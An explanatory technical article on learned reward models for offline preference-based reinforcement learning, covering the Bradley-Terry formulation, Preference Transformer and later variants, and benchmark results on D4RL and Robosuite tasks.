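# Transformer and diffusion reward models for offline preference-based reinforcement learning

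## What is a reward model in offline preference-based reinforcement learning?

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number to each step of an agent's behaviour, with higher numbers for better steps. In offline preference-based reinforcement learning, people watch pairs of short recordings and pick the better one. Researchers fit a reward model to these choices, then use its numbers to train an agent from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, so the agent never has to act during training. For years the usual reward model was a small feed-forward neural network. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a diffusion model, a kind of model better known for generating images.

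In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state at every time step (for a simulated robot, mostly joint angles and velocities), takes an action (how hard to drive each motor) and receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training aims for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor slightly below 1.

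Programmers normally write the reward by hand, which is hard when good behaviour has several parts. Kim and colleagues give the example of stable walking, where speed, energy use and an upright torso must all be combined into one number. Judging behaviour is easier than writing a reward for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots. The contractors needed three to five seconds per pair, and their judgements covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The method was online, meaning that the agent kept acting and the contractors kept judging clips of its latest behaviour.

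In the offline version, the agent learns without acting in its environment, because trial and error on a physical robot can be dangerous and an accurate simulator may not exist. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) and its fuller successor, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), took both the clips for comparison and the training data from existing recordings. In one of their experiments, the recordings contained only trips between random points of a maze. The agent learned from a small number of comparisons to circle the maze counter-clockwise, although no recording showed a full lap.

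### The two-stage pipeline

The first stage fits the reward model to a small labelled dataset. Each entry holds two segments, which are short recorded sequences of states and actions, and a label that records which segment the judge preferred, or a tie. Kim and colleagues used segments of 100 steps, about three seconds of video, and labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset. Labelling took ten minutes or less for most datasets and between one and two hours for the slowest.

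In the second stage, the researcher runs the fitted model over a much larger dataset without labels, typically around a million steps, and adds a reward to every step. The result has the same form as an ordinary offline dataset, so any offline reinforcement learning algorithm can learn a policy from it. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paired the same reward models with three different algorithms in *Uni-RLHF*, a collection of crowdsourced comparisons.

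A hundred pairs of 100-step segments cover at most 20,000 steps, or 2% of a million-step dataset. The reward model has to generalise to label the rest. In the online setting, Christiano and colleagues found that continued feedback kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. In the offline setting, the reward model gets no later feedback, so its mistakes in the first stage carry over into the second.

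### From comparisons to numbers

A judge says "this one", and the reward model has to output numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write $R(A)$ for the total reward of segment $A$, the sum of $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ over its steps, where $\hat r$ is the reward model and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The probability that the judge prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

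$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

If the totals are 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the probability is 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this with chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the model means choosing its parameters so that the predicted probabilities agree with the labels. The standard measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss. With $y = 1$ where the judge preferred $A$, $y = 0$ where the judge preferred $B$ and $y = 0.5$ for a tie, it is

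$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1 - y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big],$$

averaged over all comparisons. With totals of 2.0 and 1.0, a label in favour of $A$ costs $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$, and a label in favour of $B$ costs $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$. A tie pulls the two totals together.

The formula depends only on the difference between the totals. Totals of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 0.73, so for segments of equal length, adding any constant to every step's reward leaves the loss unchanged. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and researchers rescale the output before they train an agent on it. Christiano and colleagues shifted it to a mean of zero, while Kim and colleagues scaled it by the gap between the best and worst recorded trajectories. The constant can still affect what the agent learns. In a task that ends when the robot falls over, adding a positive constant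 to every step rewards the agent for staying upright.

Changing the scale of the rewards, unlike shifting their zero point, changes the probability. Doubling the totals to 4.0 and 2.0 raises it to 0.88, so larger rewards correspond to a more consistent judge. Real judges sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, but the plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability once the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random.

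### Which step earned the judgement?

The standard choice for $\hat r$ is an MLP reward, a multilayer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network) that takes only the current state and action as input. Yuan and colleagues use three layers of 256 units each and train three copies for stability.

Any such model has to infer a reward for each step from labels that apply to whole segments. Suppose a judge prefers a two-step segment to another segment whose total reward is 0. One reward model gives the two steps rewards of (1, 0), and another gives them (0, 1). Both totals are 1, so both models predict the preference with probability 0.73 and incur the same loss. The label doesn't show which step was good, and working that out is the problem of credit assignment.

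For a given comparison, the derivative of the loss with respect to a step's reward has the same size, $1 - P$ (here 0.27), for every step. Each comparison therefore pushes the rewards of all steps in the preferred segment up by this amount and the rewards of all steps in the other segment down by it. If the preferred segment shows good walking with one stumble, the stumble's reward gets the same upward push as the rewards of the good strides around it.

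Overlap between comparisons can help separate the rewards of individual steps. Suppose steps $x$ and $y$ occur together in the preferred segment above. If the judge elsewhere prefers a segment made of $x$ twice to one made of $y$ twice, the reward for $x$ has to be higher. Since a single network scores every step, evidence about one step also affects the scores of similar steps. A few hundred comparisons may not contain enough overlap, however. Misplaced credit does no harm if two steps always occur together, because an agent that earns the reward for one has also performed the other, but it does harm when the agent can collect the reward for $y$ and skip $x$.

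Kim and colleagues identify two assumptions behind the usual method. The first is that the reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. A non-Markovian reward also depends on earlier states and actions. The second is that every step counts equally, because the method models the judge's preference using an unweighted sum of the rewards.

Human judgments may violate both the assumption that reward depends only on the current state and action and the assumption that every step in a clip counts equally. An early event can affect how a viewer judges a later one, and some goals depend on history that the current state does not contain. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do two backflips in one jump, a task where the reward has to reflect how many rotations the robot has already completed. They argue against equal weighting by citing the psychologist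 Daniel Kahneman's work on how strongly remarkable moments affect people's evaluations. A plain sum also ignores timing. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that their formula, which has no discounting, could be read as assuming that the judge is indifferent to when things happen within a clip.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but they do not establish how large it is. An MLP reward model can account for many remarkable moments without memory. If a fall spoils a clip for the viewer and is visible in the robot's state, the model can give the falling steps a large negative reward. More generally, if a step's importance depends only on that step, the model can include it in the step's reward, and the clip's score is still a plain sum. Unequal weighting adds something only when a step's importance depends on the rest of the clip.

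Preference labels can come from people or from a script. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the researchers themselves provided the human labels, while Yuan and colleagues used about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. A script adds up the task reward (the hand-written reward that ships with a benchmark) over each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. Scripted labels take little effort to produce, and they satisfy both assumptions by construction, except that they have no random errors. The argument from human psychology is therefore no reason to expect a history-dependent model to do better on them. Human and scripted labels can also disagree. In one pair of clips, the script picked the ant-shaped robot that was nearer the goal, but the human judge picked the other one because the nearer ant had flipped over.

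### Training the agent

Once every step has a reward, an offline algorithm can learn a policy from the dataset. Most of these algorithms estimate a Q-value, the expected return after taking a given action in a given state. The textbook method computes the target for this estimate as the current reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state. Offline, the search for the best action includes actions that the dataset does not contain. The network's estimates for those actions are unreliable, and picking the maximum favours the ones that are too high. An offline agent can't correct these overestimates by trying the actions, as an online agent would.

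Three algorithms recur in work on learned rewards, each with its own remedy.

- Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never evaluates an action outside the dataset. It estimates the value of a state with a skewed average that gives more weight to the better recorded actions, and then trains the policy to copy recorded actions, the better ones more strongly.
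- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) pushes Q-values down for actions outside the dataset and up for actions inside it, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) summarises the method. The original paper, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), proves that under mild conditions the resulting estimates lie below the true values.
- TD3BC takes an existing online algorithm, TD3, and adds a supervised term that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions.

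All three algorithms use the learned reward as the reward term in the Q-value target. They differ in how closely they keep the agent to the behavior in the data, so the same reward model can look better or worse depending on which one trains the agent.

### Tasks, datasets and scores

Most experiments use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of offline datasets and simulators. Researchers still use it as a standard test, for example in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026). Three of its domains matter for learned rewards.

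In the locomotion tasks, a simulated body has to run forward as fast as it can without falling. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and HalfCheetah is a flat figure shaped like half a cheetah. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal, and the task reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Many recorded trips go elsewhere, so the agent has to join parts of different trips into one route. Adroit is a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom that twirls a pen, opens a door or hammers in a nail.

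In other tasks, from Robosuite, a simulator outside D4RL, a robot arm has to lift a cube or move a drink can into a bin. The recordings of people operating the arm come from the Robomimic benchmark.

The name of a dataset describes where its recordings came from:

| Label in the name | Domain | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| medium | Locomotion | Runs of a policy whose training stopped early |
| medium-replay | Locomotion | Everything an agent recorded in training up to the medium level |
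| medium-expert | Locomotion | Half medium runs, half expert runs |
| umaze, medium, large | AntMaze | Layout of the maze, from smallest to largest |
| play | AntMaze | Trips between hand-picked places |
| diverse | AntMaze | Trips between random places |
| human | Adroit | 25 demonstrations by a person |
| cloned | Adroit | Half demonstrations, half runs of a policy that imitates them |
| expert | Adroit | Runs of a policy fine-tuned with reinforcement learning |
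| ph, mh | Robosuite | One proficient operator (ph) or six operators of mixed skill (mh) |

The word "medium" means different things in different dataset names. In *hopper-medium-replay* it describes the skill of the recorded agent, about a third of expert performance according to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), while in *antmaze-medium-play* it describes the size of the maze.

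Raw returns differ widely between tasks, so Fu and colleagues defined a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent's return} - \text{random agent's return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random agent's return}}.$$

If a random agent earns 100 and an expert earns 3,100, an agent that earns 1,600 scores 50. An agent that outperforms the expert scores above 100. The expert reference varies by benchmark. For locomotion, it is an agent trained online. For Adroit, it is a policy that first imitated people and then improved through reinforcement learning. For AntMaze, it is an estimate of the maximum score, so an AntMaze score is roughly the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. For Robosuite, researchers report the success rate directly.

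An average over tasks can hide large differences between them. On Adroit's human and cloned datasets, typical scores are between 70 and 90 for the pen task but below 10 for the door and hammer tasks, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). The pen score therefore dominates any Adroit average of the three.

These scores measure the task reward even when the agent learned from human labels. If the judges cared about a steady gait but the task reward depends mainly on speed, an agent that satisfies the judges perfectly can still lose points. Kim and colleagues defend the practice by saying that their judges were experts who knew the tasks.

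### Transformers and diffusion models

A transformer is a neural network for sequences, and its central operation is attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every element of the sequence. To produce the output for one element, it multiplies that element's query with the keys of all elements, which gives one match score per element. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For instance, match scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the weighted average of the values, so the output for step 60 of a segment can depend on what happened at step 5. Causal attention uses a mask to set the weights of all later elements to zero, so each output depends only on the past and the present. Bidirectional attention has no mask, so every output can depend on the whole sequence.

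A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. During training one takes a data point $x_0$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon.$$

Here $t$ is the noise level (not a time step of the agent), and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows, so that less of the original remains. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise. The denoising error is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise, and training makes it small on average. With $x_0 = 1$, $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the mixture is $0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1$; if the network predicts noise of 0.4, the error is 0.01. The model generates new data by starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing a little of the predicted noise. The denoising error also tends to be lower for data that resemble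 the training data than for data that do not, and Pang and colleagues build their reward on this difference.

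## How does a transformer turn preferences over segments into rewards for single steps?

Preference Transformer computes a reward and an importance weight for every step of a segment. The reward depends on the steps up to that point, while the weight depends on the whole segment. The weighted sum of the rewards replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula. Once the model has learned from the preference labels, only the rewards go into the dataset that trains the agent.

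### An earlier reward with memory

Kim and colleagues were not the first to give a reward model a memory. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state $h$, from each step to the next. The reward depends on the hidden state as well as on the current state and action:

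$$\hat r_t = R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t),$$

where the network learns both $R$ and the update rule $\delta$. In one of their tasks, an agent moves around a flat arena and must enter one zone to pick up a key before a second zone, the treasure, pays any reward. The state contains only the agent's position. A reward model without memory can't tell whether the agent has the key, and its mean squared error in predicting the total reward of a trajectory was 7.76. The LSTM design that did best on average across the five tasks had an error of 0.39, with a hidden state of just two numbers.

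These models learned to predict each trajectory's total reward, which a script computed from the true reward, rather than learning from comparisons. Kim and colleagues adopted the architecture, doubled its hidden dimensions and trained it on preferences with the standard Bradley-Terry formula, weighting every step equally. The result is the LSTM baseline in their experiments. It drops the Markovian assumption but keeps equal weighting, whereas Preference Transformer drops both. If the transformer scores better than the LSTM, the cause could therefore be the attention, the step weights or both.

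### Inside Preference Transformer

A segment of 100 steps enters the network as 200 vectors, one per state and one per action. A linear layer, followed by a normalisation step that brings the numbers to a common scale, turns each of these into a vector of 256 numbers. The network then adds a learned vector for the step's place in the segment, using the same one for the step's state and action.

The next component is a small GPT-style causal transformer with one layer and four attention heads (sets of queries, keys and values that operate in parallel). It produces one output vector $x_t$ per step. Because of the causal mask, $x_t$ depends only on the states and actions up to step $t$.

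The new component, the preference attention layer, maps each $x_t$ to a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value. The value is a single number instead of the vector used in an ordinary transformer, and Kim and colleagues treat it as the reward $\hat r_t$. Since $x_t$ contains nothing from later steps, the reward doesn't depend on them.

This layer has a single head and no causal mask. For every step $i$ it compares the query $q_i$ with the keys of all $H$ steps in the segment and computes a weighted average of the rewards:

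$$z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} a_{it}\, \hat r_t, \qquad a_{it} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_t}}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H} e^{q_i \cdot k_{t'}}}.$$

Here $a_{it}$ is the attention from step $i$ to step $t$. The score of the segment is the average of the $z_i$, and changing the order of the two sums gives

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_{it}.$$

The importance weight $w_t$ is the average attention that step $t$ receives. If a segment has four steps and their attention to the third step is 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, the third step has a weight of 0.7. Unlike the reward, the weight can reflect later events, so a turn at step 20 may count for more because of where the robot is at step 100.

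The two weighted totals then replace $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is still the cross-entropy, and it trains the whole network at once, without labels for the weights. Reward learning takes 10,000 gradient updates, and with 1,000 AntMaze comparisons it took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. Kim and colleagues say that more layers and updates can improve the model, but they kept it small for speed. For the double backflip, they used three layers and eight heads.

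### A worked example

Suppose segments A and B each have four steps. One step in A is very good and has most of the weight, while every step in B is decent.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reward | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| A: weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 |
| A: reward × weight | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 1.46 |
| B: reward | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
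| B: weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B: reward × weight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The weighted scores are 1.46 and 0.8, so the model predicts a 0.66 probability that the judge prefers A. With the same rewards, the standard formula compares 2.6 with 3.2 and gives A a probability of 0.35.

The weights also change how credit from a label is divided among the steps. The reward at step $t$ gets a push of $(1 - P)\,w_t$, whereas in the standard model every step's reward gets the same push of $1 - P$. With $P = 0.66$, the weighted push is 0.24 for the third step and 0.034 for each of the others.

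Training also changes the attention weights. The derivative of $z_i$ with respect to the match score between steps $i$ and $t$ is $a_{it}(\hat r_t - z_i)$, so training shifts attention towards steps whose reward is above the average $z_i$ in the preferred segment and below it in the rejected one. The model can therefore fit a label by changing the rewards, the attention weights, or both.

Different combinations of rewards and weights can give a segment the same score. Segment A would also score 1.46 with equal weights and rewards of (0.08, 0.04, 5.6, 0.12), and no comparison involving A could distinguish the two solutions, because only the score enters the comparison. The same network must also produce rewards and weights for all the other segments, which narrows the possibilities somewhat. Still, a step with a high weight need not be the step that decided the judge's choice. Kim and colleagues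 did find that the weight rose sharply when the ant turned towards the goal or flipped over in the AntMaze segments they plotted. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that such weights are hard to interpret because they are learned only from labels on whole segments.

### The weights sum to one

Each row of attention sums to one, so the importance weights also sum to one. If attention is equal everywhere, every weight is $1/H$ and the score is the average reward, which is the standard model's total divided by the segment length. Kim and colleagues describe the standard model as the special case of their formula in which all weights are 1. That holds for the general formula, but the attention layer can't produce those weights, so it can match the standard model only by making the rewards $H$ times as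 large.

In the example, equal attention would give A a score of 0.65 and B a score of 0.8, so the predicted probability that A is preferred would be 0.46 instead of 0.35. B still ranks above A, but the prediction is less confident. With 100-step segments, the rewards need to be 100 times as large to offset the division by 100. A learned output layer can easily scale them up, and the researchers rescale the rewards afterwards anyway, so the factor is probably harmless.

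A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest rewards in the segment. The model can raise a segment's score by giving its steps higher rewards or by shifting weight to steps that already have high rewards. An agent can only improve its steps, because it collects rewards one by one and cannot shift weight between them.

### The agent never receives the weights

To label the dataset, Kim and colleagues feed the model the 100 most recent steps at each time $t$ and use the reward $\hat r_t$ it outputs for the last one, without the weight $w_t$. IQL then learns a policy that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, not the weighted average used to fit the model to the labels.

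In the worked example, the difference reverses the preference. The judge preferred A, and the weighted model also scores A higher. But the rewards given to the agent add up to 2.6 for A and 3.2 for B, so an agent choosing between the two would choose B (ignoring discounting). The numbers are invented for illustration. A trained model may well give high rewards to the steps it weights heavily, in which case the weighted and unweighted totals mostly agree, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

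Multiplying each reward by its weight is not a simple fix, because the same step gets a different weight in every segment that contains it, and the weight also depends on later steps. Kim and colleagues leave the use of the weights to future work, and suggest using them to choose more informative comparisons or to weight the Q-value updates.

The windows also create a smaller mismatch between training and labelling. During reward learning, the model computes the first reward in a segment from one step of history and the hundredth from 100 steps, and all 100 rewards contribute to the segment's score. When the model labels the dataset, every step after the first 99 of a trajectory is the last in its window, so almost all the rewards come from position 100. The same step can therefore get one reward at position 5 of a training segment and another at position 100 of a labelling window.

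Replacing the windows with a method that needs less computation can make the rewards worse. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that labelling a whole trajectory in one pass fails because the transformer has never learned the position vectors for the later steps. Cutting a 1,000-step trajectory into five 200-step pieces avoids those positions, but on Hopper the reward then rose and fell every 200 steps over the first 600, so part of the reward depends on where the cuts fall. A window that moves one step at a time avoids these cuts but requires one pass through the network per step, or about a million passes for a typical dataset.

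### A reward with history and a policy without it

Another mismatch is that the reward can depend on the last 100 steps, while the policy and value functions in Kim and colleagues' main experiments receive only the current state. The same action in the same state can therefore earn different rewards, and the agent doesn't receive the earlier steps that would explain the difference.

In the key-and-treasure task, suppose the dataset contains equally many visits to the treasure with and without the key, and a good reward model gives 1 to visits with the key and 0 to visits without it. A Q-function that depends only on position and action can at best learn the average, 0.5. The policy has to choose the same action at each position with or without the key, so it can't fetch the key and then head for the treasure if both routes pass through the same spot. Even a perfect reward model wouldn't fix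 this, because the agent's inputs don't include whether it has the key.

Early and colleagues solved this by giving the agent the LSTM's hidden state along with the environment's state. The reward then depends only on what the agent observes, so the problem is Markovian again. In their experiments, which were online and used scripted labels, agents that learned from the true reward without any hidden state did poorly. Agents using their best LSTM design came close to those that had both the true reward and the true hidden information, and outperformed them on two of the five tasks.

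The remedy is less straightforward with a transformer, which processes the whole window again at each step instead of updating a compact hidden state. Early and colleagues gave this as their reason for preferring an LSTM. Kim and colleagues tried a limited substitute, adding the reward predicted for the previous step to the state. The average score of agents with the transformer reward fell from 49 to 38 on AntMaze and from 84 to 77 on locomotion. They attribute the drop to IQL, whose settings suit Markovian problems. Another possible reason is that a single previous reward carries little information about 100 steps of history. The test doesn't show how agents would perform with the full history.

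The harm from the mismatch depends on the task. In running tasks, a policy can detect stumbling from the current state. When the missing information concerns something like a key or the number of completed rotations, the policy can't recover it from the state.

### Importance from a source other than the labels

Preference Transformer has to learn both the reward and the importance weight of each step from a few hundred comparisons. Two later methods take the importance weights from elsewhere and keep a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

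Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, derive the importance of each step from a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the preceding ones. Their world model is a transformer and needs no preference labels, because every recorded transition shows what came next. They average its attention over the layers to get an importance $\alpha_t$ for each step. They assume that the steps most useful for predicting what follows are also the ones a judge notices.

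The importance is not itself a reward, because a fall can matter as much as a success. The method therefore takes the total reward $\hat G$ that the reward model currently predicts for the segment, divides it among the steps in proportion to $\alpha_t$, and pulls each predicted reward towards its share:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}_t\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2.$$

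If segment A from the example has a predicted total of 2.6 and importances of (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), the targets are 0.26, 0.26, 1.82 and 0.26. The reward itself includes the importance, so this information isn't lost when the agent starts to learn.

Verma and Metcalf tested the method online with scripted labels. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons, its average normalised success rate was 0.66, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE, the online method they built on. On locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, its normalised return was 0.59, compared with 0.48 for PEBBLE. Dividing the total equally among the steps did about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better, which suggests that the importances account for much of the gain. When the second loss term was so large that the preferences had almost no effect, the agent learned nothing.

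Verma and Metcalf did not compare their method with Preference Transformer. They object that a transformer makes the reward more complex, that it ties the method to one architecture, and that nobody had extended it to online learning. The last objection is not quite right, since Kim and colleagues trained their backflipping robot online, with 300 comparisons. Verma and Metcalf also say that the weakness of their own approach is that different people may find different moments important.

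Gao and colleagues keep the weighted Bradley-Terry score and derive the weights from an expert demonstration. For each step they find the distance $d_t$ to the most similar state and action in the demonstration, and set

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{-d_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

A small $\tau$ puts nearly all the weight on the step closest to the expert's behaviour, and a large one makes the weights equal. Given one demonstration and 100 scripted comparisons per task, the new method averages a 62% success rate on eight Meta-World tasks, compared with 45% for an MLP reward and 34% for Preference Transformer. Only the new method had the demonstration, so part of the gap may come from that extra information. The formula has the same form as Preference Transformer's, and the weighted score can still differ from the plain sum of rewards.

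### Transformers without separate weights

*PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) drops the separate weights but keeps the history. Its main change is to the input. Preference Transformer puts states and actions into a single sequence, but Zhao and colleagues argue that the two follow different dynamics and that judges respond to how they interact, for example to the force of a gripper and how an object deforms under it.

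PrefMMT therefore runs the states through one causal transformer and the actions through another, each with three layers. A joint encoder then matches queries from the states against keys from the actions, and vice versa, still without access to later steps. The model averages the two outputs to get one reward per step. A segment's score is the unweighted sum of these rewards, and the agent receives the same rewards through a moving window, which removes the mismatch caused by dropping the weights.

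Zhao and colleagues say that each reward already includes its weight, since attention has influenced it. But a causal reward can't depend on later events, so PrefMMT can no longer weight a step by what it led to.

The PrefMMT paper trained all reward models on 100 human comparisons per task and used IQL to train the agents. PrefMMT averaged 88 against Preference Transformer's 83 on locomotion and 56 against 41 on AntMaze, and its success rate on Meta-World was 73% against 62%. Removing either the separate encoders or the joint encoder brought the locomotion and AntMaze averages below those of Preference Transformer. Both reduced versions still sum the step rewards without weights, so removing the weights does not by itself explain the improvement. Model size may explain some of it, because the standard Preference Transformer has one causal layer and its paper had already reported that more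 layers can help.

Wrong labels prompted a different change. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) reuses comparisons from one robot task, such as pressing a button, in another, such as opening a window. It matches the segments of the two tasks so that segments close together in the first have partners close together in the second. To label a new pair, it averages the labels of the matched old pairs and rounds the result to a preference for one segment or the other. On average, 75% of these labels were correct.

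If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a model that fits every label closely will learn bad rewards. Liu and colleagues replaced the preference attention layer of Preference Transformer with two small feed-forward branches, which output a mean and a variance for the reward of each step. The loss is computed on two predictions of the preference, one from the means and one from rewards sampled from the distributions. A larger variance is meant to represent greater uncertainty. Since the network could reduce its loss by shrinking all variances to zero, another term penalises variances that are too small.

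With the transferred labels, agents averaged a 71% success rate using the original Preference Transformer and 78% using the robust version. The original reached 84% with scripted labels for the new task. The robust version both adds the variance and removes the importance weights, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. It does show that a transformer reward can work well on these tasks without the weights.

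Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, question whether the agent should learn from single-step rewards. They argue that a preference between segments does not determine how much credit each step deserves, so existing methods let the agent depend on whichever division of credit the model happened to learn. They cite Preference Transformer as a method that queries its model on individual steps. This is slightly inaccurate, because that model receives a window of 100 steps, but the agent does receive a separate reward for each step.

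Their model learns advantages instead of rewards, where the advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's usual choice in that state. One version of the model is a transformer that outputs an advantage for every step, and the sum over the segment, $A(\tau)$, goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy then learns by imitating recorded segments, with more weight on the better ones:

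$$\max_\pi \; \sum_{\tau} \exp\!\big(A(\tau)/\lambda\big) \sum_{(s_t, a_t) \in \tau} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

If two segments have advantages of 1.46 and 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, each action in the better segment counts 3.7 times as much as each action in the other. The policy copies all segments equally when $\lambda$ is very large and only a handful of them when it is very small.

The agent now learns from the same quantity that the model fitted to the labels, but every action in a segment gets equal weight. The policy therefore imitates a stumble in a good segment as strongly as the strides around it, and only other segments can correct that. Taranovic and colleagues report that PAWS consistently outperforms existing preference-based methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks, using labels from an oracle with access to the true rewards or Q-values.

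## Do agents trained on transformer rewards perform better?

Agents trained on transformer rewards did much better on AntMaze in the original experiment. With human labels and IQL, Kim and colleagues got an average score of 49.4 using Preference Transformer and 20.2 using an MLP reward. A year later, Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with more labels and a stronger MLP, and agents trained on the two rewards scored almost the same on the same mazes. On locomotion, the transformer does better in some experiments and worse in others, and the result often depends on a single Hopper dataset.

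### The 2023 experiment

Kim and colleagues drew random pairs of segments from each dataset and labelled the pairs themselves. They fitted three reward models to the same labels: a two-layer MLP, the LSTM adapted from Early and colleagues, and Preference Transformer. They then trained agents using IQL with its original settings. They repeated reward learning and agent training with eight random seeds, and also trained agents on the task reward for reference. The table gives the mean normalised score over the eight runs, or the mean success rate for the lift and can tasks.

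| Dataset | Comparisons | MLP | LSTM | Transformer | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-medium-play | 100 | 31.1 | 62.9 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 100 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 65.3 | 68.1 |
| antmaze-large-play | 1,000 | 24.3 | 14.1 | 42.4 | 48.8 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 19.6 | 44.4 |
| **AntMaze average** | | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 500 | 11.6 | 57.9 | 84.5 | 83.1 |
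| hopper-medium-expert | 100 | 57.8 | 38.6 | 69.0 | 73.6 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 500 | 72.1 | 77.0 | 71.3 | 73.1 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 100 | 108.3 | 110.4 | 110.1 | 107.8 |
| **Locomotion average** | | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| lift-ph | 100 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 96.8 |
| lift-mh | 500 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| can-ph | 100 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 69.7 | 74.5 |
| can-mh | 500 | 47.5 | 30.5 | 50.5 | 56.3 |
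| **Robosuite average** | | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

On the four AntMaze datasets, the transformer beat the MLP by 14 to 46 points. These gaps are roughly three to thirteen times their standard errors, so the choice of random seeds doesn't explain them. But all eight runs used the same hundred comparisons, and a different hundred might have helped or hurt either model.

Memory alone did not produce the gain. The LSTM also reads the history, yet its AntMaze average was only four points above the MLP's. It did well on medium-play but fell below the MLP on both large mazes, and its agents did not reach the goal in any of the eight runs on large-diverse.

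The transformer's 21-point lead on locomotion comes mostly from hopper-medium-replay. The MLP averages 11.6 there with a standard deviation of 30.3, which is about what one run near 92 and seven runs near 0 would give. The transformer averages 84.5 with a standard deviation of 4.1, so it seems to have worked every time. That could be a real advantage, since a reward model that works once in eight attempts is not much use, but it is only one dataset. Without that dataset, the averages are 79.4 for the MLP and 83.5 for the transformer. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from hopper-medium-expert, where the standard deviations are 24 for the MLP and 34 for the transformer.

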